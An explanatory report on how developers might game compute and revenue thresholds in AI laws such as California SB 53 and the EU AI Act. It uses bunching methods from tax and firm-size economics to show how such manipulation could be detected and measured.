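# Detecting strategic manipulation of AI metrics near regulatory and contractual thresholds

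## The thresholds in AI rules, and what each one measures

Many rules and contracts that govern artificial intelligence (AI) use thresholds, which are values of a measured quantity at which legal or contractual duties change. The quantity may be the computation used to train a model, a developer's revenue, the performance of a chip or a score on a test. When crossing a threshold would be burdensome, whoever controls the quantity has a reason to avoid crossing it, and some will do so without changing anything the rule was meant to address. Economists have long studied this behaviour at tax and accounting thresholds. It is a newer concern in AI because the main legal thresholds took effect only in 2025 or later.

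California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time of release, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Suppose two developers train language models of almost equal ability, one with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.02 × 10^26, about 4% more. If the first developer has trained nothing larger, only the second has these duties.

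The same law also sets a revenue threshold, which has greater consequences. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments with each release. Only they face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, for breaking the law's transparency and reporting rules. A frontier developer with combined revenues of $499 million must still publish a transparency report, but faces no such penalty if it doesn't.

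### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute partly for this reason, since one figure can replace separate limits on model size and data size, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also considered listing the abilities that make a model general-purpose, but judged this infeasible.

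Another advantage of compute is that a developer can work out the total when it plans a training run, before there is a finished model to test. California's definition relies on this, since it covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass 10^26. *Article 52* of the European Union's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold for the most advanced models, or of learning that it will pass it.

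The remaining argument is that compute tracks ability. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. But when Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose totals were known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24, which put the model on the wrong side of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Compute reliably separates a small model from one a hundred times larger, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when their totals differ by only a few per cent. Developers trying to stay just under a threshold will be working within that narrow range.

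The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy". One of its examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but falls outside the rules for general-purpose models because it can only transcribe speech. Another weakness is that the count may omit some of the computation used to develop a model.

The California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can know their status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on verification. Epoch lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it rates only nine of its compute estimates for them as high-precision and labels ten as speculative.

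### The legal lines

New York and Illinois have adopted both of California's thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million, but legislators switched to California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois act also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not.

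| Rule | Line | Status above the line | Main duties that begin there | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | A modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute | The modifier counts as a provider | The same duties, for the modification only; all systemic-risk duties if the original model carried them | 2 August 2025 |
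| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, no false statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The above, plus revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developer | Published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments, exposure to civil penalties | 1 January 2026 |
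| New York RAISE Act | Both California lines | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Both California lines | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers also a disclosure statement, then a risk framework and yearly audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

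A developer gains less by stopping just short of a European threshold than an American one. In the EU, "systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the Union market, and 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of it. A provider above that threshold can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it that meets other criteria, so stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 gives a developer only partial protection. The 10^23 threshold is even less binding, because the guidelines treat it as an indication that a model's actual range of abilities can override in either direction. In the three American states, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it falls outside the definition.

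Because the states agree on that threshold, crossing it also has greater consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers will operate in all three states. From January 2027, one decision about the size of a training run will determine a developer's position under all three laws.

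Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Epoch puts Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company adapting it would become a provider only after adding about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out the original total, the threshold is one third of 10^23 FLOP, or one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists both figures (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

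The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Compute and revenue are the lines that legislatures have mostly chosen, but AI rules and contracts contain several others:

- Export controls set chip performance limits, above which a manufacturer needs a licence to sell to certain countries.
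- An evaluation cutoff is a test score that decides how a regulator, a buyer or the developer itself will treat a model.
- A capability trigger is a level of measured ability at which a developer must, or has promised to, add safeguards; SB 53 makes large developers publish how they define and assess such levels.
- A contract milestone is an event, such as reaching a stated profit or a stated level of AI, at which payments or rights between companies change.

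### How many models the compute lines catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the public total in April 2025 at about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. To forecast model counts through 2028, they projected the world's total AI compute, growing by a median factor of about 4.1 a year, and allocated a share to training models that developers release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028 they expect 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch's database.

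Actual counts are harder to find than forecasts. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25 has no entries newer than mid-2025, and it names 22 more that might belong there. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch puts between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. California's threshold falls in the middle of that range, so an outsider could not have told whether the model exceeded it. In 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful", well short of Epoch's median forecast for the start of 2027. Either growth has been slower than Epoch expected or, perhaps more likely, developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to keep count.

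None of these figures is a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example, while companies that modify models could add to the total. They also suggest that the rules may make developers less willing to release models above the thresholds, which bears directly on manipulation. Their forecast leaves out that reaction, so it is closer to an estimate of what would happen if the thresholds did not deter developers.

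### Real response, relabelling and false reporting

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and later publishes a total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference could have several explanations.

The developer may have ended the run early and released a smaller, slightly weaker model. This response is a real change in conduct.

Or the developer did all the work it had planned, but used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text with an older model and classed that part as separate research. This is relabelling, which changes how the work is counted but not the work itself. California's definition covers the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications". It does not mention generated text, so the developer could argue that this compute doesn't count, though a court might or might not agree. Developers can relabel revenue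 in a similar way where accounting rules let them choose the year in which a sale counts.

Or the developer's own logs show 1.1 × 10^26 and it published the lower number anyway, which is false reporting.

The law allows developers to train smaller models and stay behind the frontier, and SB 53's preamble lists sparing smaller companies behind the frontier as one of its aims. A real reduction in compute can still be gaming if a developer makes it only to escape the duties and makes up the lost ability in some other way. From outside, this looks the same as training more efficiently for ordinary reasons, which is not gaming.

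Relabelling raises a question about what a definition means. A regulator can answer it by ruling on the disputed item or by asking the legislature for clearer wording. How much blame the developer deserves depends on how strained its reading was. In a false reporting case, an investigator has to establish whether the report was false and whether the developer knew, which requires the logs or a witness who saw them.

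Current law only partly covers false compute totals. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it does not specifically mention compute totals. A large developer that hid a total above the compute threshold would still be liable for the documents it failed to publish, but a smaller one would escape the Act's civil penalties. New York will be able to charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it leaves false information in its disclosure statement uncorrected. For that statement, the statute lists the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts but not compute, though the regulator may ask for more.

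All of these histories appear in a data set as the same entry, 9.5 × 10^25. An investigator who took that number as proof of a lie could wrongly accuse a developer that had only trained a smaller model.

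## Why a firm stops just short of a line, and how the pile-up is measured

If a dozen developers published compute totals between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and almost none published one slightly higher, the legal threshold at 10^26 would be the most likely explanation. Economists call this bunching, meaning that more cases fall just on the favoured side of a threshold than they would in a smooth distribution. They learned to explain and measure it mainly from income tax returns, which are plentiful and for which the tax schedule sets the cost of crossing a threshold.

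### Kinks and notches

At some thresholds, which economists call kinks, the burden only starts to rise gradually. The usual example is a tax bracket whose higher rate applies only to income above the limit. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010) quote a Danish construction worker: "By the end of November some of my colleagues stop working." Those colleagues had earned enough that year to reach the top bracket. Another week's work would still have increased their take-home pay, but by less than a week's work had before.

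Suppose the tax rate rises from 30% to 40% on income above 50,000. Above that point, workers keep 60 of each extra 100 they earn instead of 70, so those who would have earned more than 50,000 cut back a little. The size of the cut depends on their elasticity, which is the percentage change in income when the share they keep changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, they cut back by about 4%. Someone who would have earned 60,000 still earns well above 50,000, but everyone who would have earned between 50,000 and about 52,000 now earns exactly 50,000. The person at the top of that range is called the marginal buncher.

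Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, measured the pile-up on US tax returns and inferred the elasticity from it. Saez found bunching at only two kinks, the income where tax first becomes due and the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. At the credit's kink, only the self-employed bunched, which a simple model of tax evasion could explain.

A notch is a threshold at which the total burden jumps. The American compute thresholds are notches because crossing 10^26 operations brings all the duties of a frontier developer at once. Pakistan's income tax also had notches because each bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, used the Pakistani notches to extend Saez's method.

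One of those notches was at 500,000 rupees. A self-employed person who earned exactly that much paid 10% in tax and kept 450,000. Earning one more rupee raised the rate to 12.5% on all income, which added 12,500 rupees in tax, and take-home income did not recover to 450,000 until earnings reached about 514,300. Nobody who values money and free time should choose an income between 500,000 and 514,300, because stopping at 500,000 leaves more money for less work. Kleven and Waseem call this range the region of strictly dominated choice.

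The notch also affects people who would have earned more than that. Someone who earns 525,000 keeps about 459,400, so the last 25,000 of earnings add only 9,400 to take-home income, and many people would rather not do the extra work. The marginal buncher is the person at the higher income where stopping at the notch and crossing it are equally attractive. The theory therefore predicts a pile-up below a notch and a gap above it, whereas an ordinary kink produces only the pile-up.

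### A developer near the compute threshold

The same reasoning works for training compute. Let a developer gain a·ln(C) from a model trained with C operations, where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount. Each operation costs k. The developer's net gain is

a·ln(C) − k·C

and it is greatest where the value of one more operation, a/C, equals its price, k. The developer therefore wants C* = a/k operations and spends k·C* = a on them, which makes a the planned training budget.

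Now a law imposes a fixed compliance cost F on any total above a threshold T. Write r for C*/T, the planned run as a multiple of the threshold. If the developer goes ahead as planned, it ends up with a·ln(C*) − a − F. If it stops at T, it ends up with a·ln(T) − a/r, because a run of size T costs a/r. Subtracting one from the other shows that it does better to stop at T when

a(ln r − 1 + 1/r) < F.

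The left-hand side is the developer's net loss from training a smaller model than it wanted. It gives up a·ln r in value but saves a(1 − 1/r) in compute.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on 1.23 × 10^26 operations, and crossing the 10^26 line would add $2 million in compliance costs. If it stops at 10^26, it gives up $20.7 million in value and saves $18.7 million in compute, for a net loss of $2 million. That equals the cost of compliance, so this marginal developer is indifferent between stopping and crossing. A developer with the same budget that wanted 1.1 × 10^26 operations would lose only about $0.4 million by stopping, so it stops. One that wanted 1.5 × 10^26 would lose $7.2 million, so it crosses and complies.

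| Compliance cost, as a share of the planned budget | Largest planned run that stops at the threshold | Compute that this developer cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.11 × T | 10% |
| 2% | 1.23 × T | 19% |
| 10% | 1.62 × T | 38% |

Even a small compliance cost F can lead developers to shrink runs planned well above the threshold T. Cutting a run slightly below its ideal size loses them almost nothing, because the last operations were barely worth their price. When F is small, the range of affected runs is about √(2F/a), so quadrupling F only doubles the range. A kink would affect a much narrower range. With a 2% surcharge on each operation above T, for example, developers would cut back only the runs planned within 2% of the threshold.

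These figures depend on the logarithm, which fixes the elasticity of compute with respect to its price at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the range would be about half as wide. F is also hard to estimate because it includes delay and disclosure as well as lawyers' fees. In the American states, a developer bears much of it only once. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 remains a frontier developer, so it gains little by keeping its next model below the line. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to each model, so a developer has a reason to stop short every time.

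Compute also lacks a true counterpart to the dominated region. Earning 505,000 rupees in Pakistan was a mistake whatever the taxpayer's preferences, but a developer that stops at 1.02 × 10^26 operations gets a better model from the extra compute, and an outsider can't tell how much that model is worth to it. California's $500 million revenue threshold comes closer to creating a dominated region. If compliance costs $1 million a year and a company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it earns less profit with revenue between $500 million and $505 million than it would by stopping at $500 million.

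### Measuring the pile-up

To measure bunching, an investigator has to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. Economists call this the counterfactual distribution. The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Sort the cases into narrow bins by the running variable, which is the quantity that the rule compares with the threshold, and count the cases in each bin. Kleven and Waseem used bins 500 rupees wide.
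2. Leave out a window around the threshold, wide enough to cover both the pile-up and the gap.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a polynomial, to the counts in the remaining bins.
4. Extend the curve across the window. This is the estimated counterfactual.
5. Subtract the curve from the actual counts on the favoured side. The difference is the excess mass. Divide it by the average height of the curve, so that the result does not depend on how many cases there are overall.
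6. Estimate the error by bootstrapping: add randomly drawn residuals (the differences between actual and fitted counts) to the fitted counts, repeat the whole estimate many times, and take the standard deviation of the results.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 amount to the regression

c_j = β_0 + β_1·z_j + … + β_p·z_j^p + γ_j + ν_j

where c_j is the number of cases in bin j, z_j is the value of the running variable there and ν_j is the residual. The term γ_j is free to take any value inside the window and is zero outside it, so the bins near the threshold have no influence on the curve.

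Early researchers picked the window by eye, according to a guide on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Kleven and Waseem picked only the lower edge by eye, because the pile-up began sharply there. Everyone who stopped at the notch must be missing from somewhere above it, so they set the upper edge by widening the window in small steps until the missing cases above the notch equalled the excess cases below it.

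Rounding can also create a pile-up. Many self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in even thousands, and the tax notches were also at round numbers, so some of the pile-up would have appeared without any tax. Kleven and Waseem accounted for this by separately analysing filers who didn't report even thousands, and by comparing the notches with equally round incomes where the tax didn't change. Compute thresholds are powers of ten, so rounding can affect them too. A developer that rounds 1.04 × 10^26 to "about 10^26" adds to the pile-up without having avoided the threshold.

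The method also needs a lot of data. Kleven and Waseem had about 4 million tax returns, but Kumar and Manning's forecast implies roughly 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If models were equally dense on a logarithmic scale above 10^26, the band from 10^26 to 1.23 × 10^26 would hold about eight, too few to fit a curve with any confidence.

### What Pakistani taxpayers did

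Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below every notch and missing cases above it. The version of the study in Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, reports the size of the effect at the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees. Among self-employed filers who did not round their reported income, the excess mass was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the counterfactual. The missing mass faded out about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each notch, so the most responsive people had cut their reported income by around 10%.

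Many filers still reported incomes in the dominated regions, however. Just above 500,000 rupees, the number of self-employed filers was 51% of what the curve predicted, and just above 600,000 it was 86%. Among wage earners the share was about 90%. Economists use the term frictions for whatever keeps people in such a region, including inattention and the difficulty of changing plans. Wage earners often have fixed hours and pay. Some of the self-employed seem to have misunderstood the tax. In most years, filers in the dominated regions were roughly twice as likely as those in the bunching regions to have entered a tax bill that did not match their income. Very few filers stayed in a dominated region for three years in a row.

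Only frictions can explain why someone stays in a dominated region, so Kleven and Waseem used the share who stayed there to correct their estimates. If half of the people with a clear reason to move stay put, the pile-up is about half as large as it would otherwise be. They estimated that bunching among the self-employed would have been two to seven times larger without frictions. The underlying elasticities were still modest, mostly between 0.05 and 0.25, because notches give people such a strong reason to move that even those who respond weakly to ordinary tax rates will bunch.

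AI developers face frictions too. A company that has booked a cluster of chips for a fixed period saves little by ending a run early, and a team that restarts a failed run may pass the threshold by accident. But developers choose the size of their runs, which makes them more like the self-employed than wage earners. They also employ lawyers who know where the thresholds are. The Pakistani correction can't be applied to them because it relies on a region that everyone has reason to avoid, and AI developers face no such region.

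The best evidence that the notches caused the bunching came from a change in the law. In 2008 Pakistan reformed the tax schedule for wage earners and in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem (2012) reported in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of their study, that the bunching and the missing mass at the old notches disappeared. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

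None of this shows whether people earned less or only reported less. For wage earners, the 2012 version compared bunching in taxable income with bunching in employer-reported wages, which are harder to falsify. It attributed about two thirds of the response to real changes in earnings.

Another study in Waseem's thesis uses theory to separate real changes in production from misreporting. Pakistani companies paid the greater of 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, so the tax base switched from profits to turnover when profits fell below 1.43% of turnover. The switch hardly changed the reward for producing more, but below that rate a company no longer saved tax by exaggerating its costs. The excess mass at the switch was 4.44 times the height of the counterfactual. With bins 0.214 percentage points wide, that means the marginal company raised its reported profit rate by about one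 percentage point. Real changes in production could explain this only if the elasticity of output were 133, which is absurd, so misreporting must account for nearly all of it. When Pakistan suspended the turnover tax in 2008, the excess mass fell to 0.02.

This kind of argument could work for AI wherever a threshold gives developers a strong reason to change a number but almost no reason to change their conduct. Compute thresholds don't qualify, because developers can avoid them by training a smaller model.

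The estimate of 4.44 also depends heavily on the choice of curve and window. Polynomials of other orders, from third to seventh, gave results between 3.92 and 6.05 on the same data, and changing the window gave results as low as 1.83. The bootstrapped standard error was about 0.1 each time, so it captured almost none of this uncertainty. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) replaces the window with a single parameter for how lumpy people's choices are. Its simulations suggest that, with frictions, the conventional method may underestimate elasticities and overstate its own precision.

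### The dispute over the size of the response

No data can check the counterfactual curve inside the window, because the people it describes have moved. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) formalized this objection in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. The excess mass is roughly the height of the counterfactual multiplied by the width of the range from which people moved. An investigator who observes only this product can't recover the width without assuming the height.

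The same pile-up of eight surplus models just below 10^26 FLOP can imply compliance costs that differ by almost a factor of four, depending on how many models developers would otherwise have trained above the threshold. If they would have trained four in each 10% step, the eight came from a range 20% wide, which implies a cost of about 1.6% of the budget in the compliance-cost model above. If they would have trained eight in each step, the range was 10% wide and the implied cost is only 0.4%.

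Blomquist and colleagues proved that the problem is general. In the standard model that Saez used, for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences will reproduce the observed incomes exactly. They accept that bunching at a kink shows that people respond to the tax, provided that preferences vary smoothly, but they object to using it to measure how strongly people respond. Saez, and Kleven in a 2016 review, had argued that a straight line is a safe approximation when a kink is small, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Blomquist and colleagues answer that the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, which is what the investigator is trying to find.

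They also showed how much the assumption matters, using US tax returns from the 1960s. They assumed only that the counterfactual density of preferences inside the window stayed between its values at the two edges. With a window of $1,000 on either side of the kink, the elasticity could lie anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144. With $4,000 on either side, the range was 0 to 1.5.

One answer to the objection is to accept a range of elasticities and narrow it with reasonable assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert limit how steeply the unseen density can rise or fall, which rules out the sudden peaks and dips that extreme elasticities would need. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) obtains bounds by restricting how the distributions can curve. Song (2024) gets a single value by making the strong assumption that the counterfactual density is analytic, so its shape on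 one stretch determines its shape everywhere. Song also derives bounds under weaker assumptions.

The more convincing answer is to find the counterfactual somewhere else. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, list several sources researchers have used, including states with different tax laws and workers of an age at which the kink does not apply. They show that once the counterfactual is known, the bounds can be narrow even if people differ in how they respond. For self-employed Norwegians, they put the average elasticity at no more than 0.073, or 0.161 if changes in income themselves also affect how much people work. But they estimated the counterfactual for this group by fitting a curve around the kink, so the objection still applies to those figures.

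Another option is to follow the same people over time. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that data from a single year can mislead when this year's choice depends on last year's, or when people near the threshold drop out of the data. The second problem is a danger for AI, because a developer close to a compute threshold can stop publishing its totals.

The objection is stronger for AI thresholds than for taxes. Economists can read the size of each notch from the tax schedule, so they have only the elasticity to estimate. Nobody outside a developer knows what compliance costs it or how much it would pay for a slightly larger model, and investigators can't infer both from a pile-up. Models trained before the laws took effect are the obvious source for a counterfactual, but the world's AI compute is growing about fourfold a year, so a run that was exceptional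 in 2024 may be ordinary by 2027. An investigator would have to allow for that growth before attributing any gap to the law.

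## What firms did at tax, size and earnings thresholds

Companies leave more records than individual taxpayers do, so investigators have a better chance of working out how a cluster near a threshold arose. Many French firms close to a size threshold left employees out of the headcount on their tax forms. American companies near an audit threshold took on debt and paid cash to their shareholders. Chinese firms that had to reach a research target did some extra research but also relabeled other spending as research. The best-known evidence concerns companies that report a small profit rather than a small loss. It is also the most disputed, because some accounting researchers think the pattern comes from how other researchers handled the data.

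### French firms with 49 employees

In the 2000s, a French company that grew from 49 to 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers. On the tax form, each firm reports the average of its headcounts on the last day of each quarter. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees, after a bulge that began at about 46. American data had no such bulge. French firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have the same headcount the next year (12%) than those with 47 (4%) or 52 (2%).

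To put a price on the duties, they used a regularity in the sizes of firms. In most countries the number of firms with n employees falls in proportion to n^(−β), which is called a power law and appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. In France the line had a similar slope on both sides of 50 but sat lower beyond it. In their model, managers differ in ability, and passing 49 employees brings a fixed cost plus a surcharge on every worker's wage. If τ is one plus the surcharge, the number of firms at each size well above the threshold changes by the factor

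T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

where θ describes how output grows with the workforce. At θ = 0.8, doubling the number of workers raises output by 74%. They estimated β at about 1.8 and the surcharge at 2.3%, and with those values the formula makes firms well above 50 employees about 9% scarcer than the line from below would predict.

The estimated fixed cost was negative, about −0.94 of one worker's wage. The total burden at 50 employees was therefore only about a fifth of a wage (50 × 0.023 − 0.94), and each further worker added 2.3% of a wage. That makes the threshold a small notch followed by a kink. In the model, no firm chooses a size between 50 and about 58.

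Garicano and his co-authors used these estimates to put the cost of the rules at 3.4% of GDP. The cost would be 1.3% if wages could fall freely, so more than half of the estimate comes from an assumption about how far French wages adjust. The size of the surcharge depends on θ, which they took from earlier research. The surcharge is 5.9% if θ is 0.5 and 0.7% if θ is 0.9.

All of this assumes that firms really stayed small. Garicano and colleagues doubted that underreporting of staff mattered much. Workers are hard to hide because they have contracts and pension rights, and in 2009 the state employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more staff. Annual hours per worker also rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, as did investment per worker, which suggests that firms really adjusted. Independent firms bunched below the threshold as well as subsidiaries,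 so owners splitting one company into two could not explain all of the bunching.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the headcounts firms declared on tax forms against social security records, in which employers list every worker individually. They used these records to recalculate each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015 under the tax form's definition, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

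At every size, only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the rebuilt number of employees. Even among firms with 30 or 40 employees, which had nothing to gain, about half declared too few, so a mismatch alone was weak evidence of dishonesty. But the share declaring too few rose to about 70% close to the threshold. Declarations exactly one employee short became much more common among firms with 50 employees, as did declarations two short at 51 and three short at 52. Each of these errors brought the declared count to 49, and careless bookkeeping would not keep producing errors of exactly the size needed to do that. Smaller peaks of the same kind were still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

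They also tested the opposite explanation, that the peak was real and random errors in the social security count had blurred it. Such errors would shift some firms from 49 up to 50 and others down to 48. That would have produced a cluster of firms that declared 49 employees but had a rebuilt count of 48, and there was none.

Firms got away with this because almost nobody checked. The headcount on the tax form did not normally affect the tax bill, so a false figure carried no fine. Labour inspectors looked for workers missing from social security rather than for wrong totals. The main legal duties depended on a different measure, the workforce in full-time equivalents over at least 12 months in the previous three years. Trade unions and individual employees could see the headcount that the firm had made public, but they did not have the information to calculate this measure.

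Among firms with a single site, the share that had a works council or had held an election for one jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount, which was public, reached 50. There was no such jump at 50 full-time equivalents, although that was the legal threshold.

Even an honest count could be disputed. Workers at one company went to court in 2009 over profit-sharing for 2005. The works council's auditor put the workforce in November 2004 at 50.31, while the employer's auditor put it at 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure only in June 2017.

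The peak at 49 seems to be largely false reporting. False reporting also weakens some of the evidence for real adjustment, because a firm with 53 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest 8% more per worker than it does. The cost of the duties is less clear. Most of the estimated cost comes from the 9% shortage of larger firms rather than the peak, and Garicano and his colleagues found similar costs using social security data. Askenazy and colleagues saw no break in those data, but they relied on histograms, in which a 9% shift would be easy to miss.

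Firms that declared 50 or more employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 for a firm with 50 employees. Works councils and profit-sharing could account for most of the difference. Some of that money went to workers, so that part was a loss to the owners but not to the economy. Firms that under-declared did not grow more slowly afterwards than those that did not, but they had been growing faster beforehand, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of under-declaring.

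### American companies below $75 million

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404(b) requires a company to hire an outside auditor to vouch for its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Many researchers consider this the act's most expensive provision. The securities regulator temporarily exempted companies with a public float below $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold on the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter.

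Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected 160,988 yearly float figures from company reports for 1993 to 2015, of which 21,848 lay between $50 million and $150 million. Dharmapala sorted these into $1 million bins and fitted a curve to the bins outside the range from $66 million to $83 million. Before 2003, slightly fewer companies were just below $75 million than the curve predicted, but chance could easily explain the difference. From 2003 onwards, there were 1,272 cases between $66 million and $75 million, 151 more than the curve predicted. On the usual assumptions, the companies that moved had cut their float by up to $1.2 million, or less than 2%.

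The comparison between the two periods is persuasive because it shows the distribution near the threshold when companies had no reason to avoid it, which most bunching studies lack. If companies gathered below $75 million because it is a round number, they would have done so in the 1990s too. A curve that fitted badly at that point would probably have produced a false excess in both periods. The data changed little in other ways. Among companies with floats between $50 million and $150 million, the average float and its spread were similar in both periods. The number of reports collected in that range stayed close to 1,000 a year from 2001 to 2005. Dharmapala also looked for bunching in the earlier period at $57 million, the inflation-adjusted equivalent of $75 million, and found none.

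Such a comparison can still mislead if something else happened at the same time. Here, companies above $75 million also had to start filing their reports sooner. The pile-up is therefore good evidence that companies were avoiding regulation, but it does not show which rule they were avoiding.

When bunching coincides with a rule, chance is a much less likely explanation if the pattern repeats across several rules. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three float thresholds whose rules applied in different years. Companies bunched below $25 million until 2007, during the period when smaller companies could disclose less, and below $75 million after 2002. Newly listed companies bunched below $700 million from 2012, when staying under that value began to bring several exemptions. There was no bunching at these thresholds in the years without the rule, or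 at three other values to which no rule applied.

Dharmapala's finding that companies responded is more secure than the estimate of how much they responded. There were 151 extra cases below the threshold but only 56 missing above it. Companies leaving the stock market can't explain the difference, because their departure would have increased the number missing. When Dharmapala built the counterfactual from the 1990s distribution instead, the excess fell to 107. The number missing was also 107, but Dharmapala had scaled the older distribution to make the two numbers agree, so the match is not an independent check.

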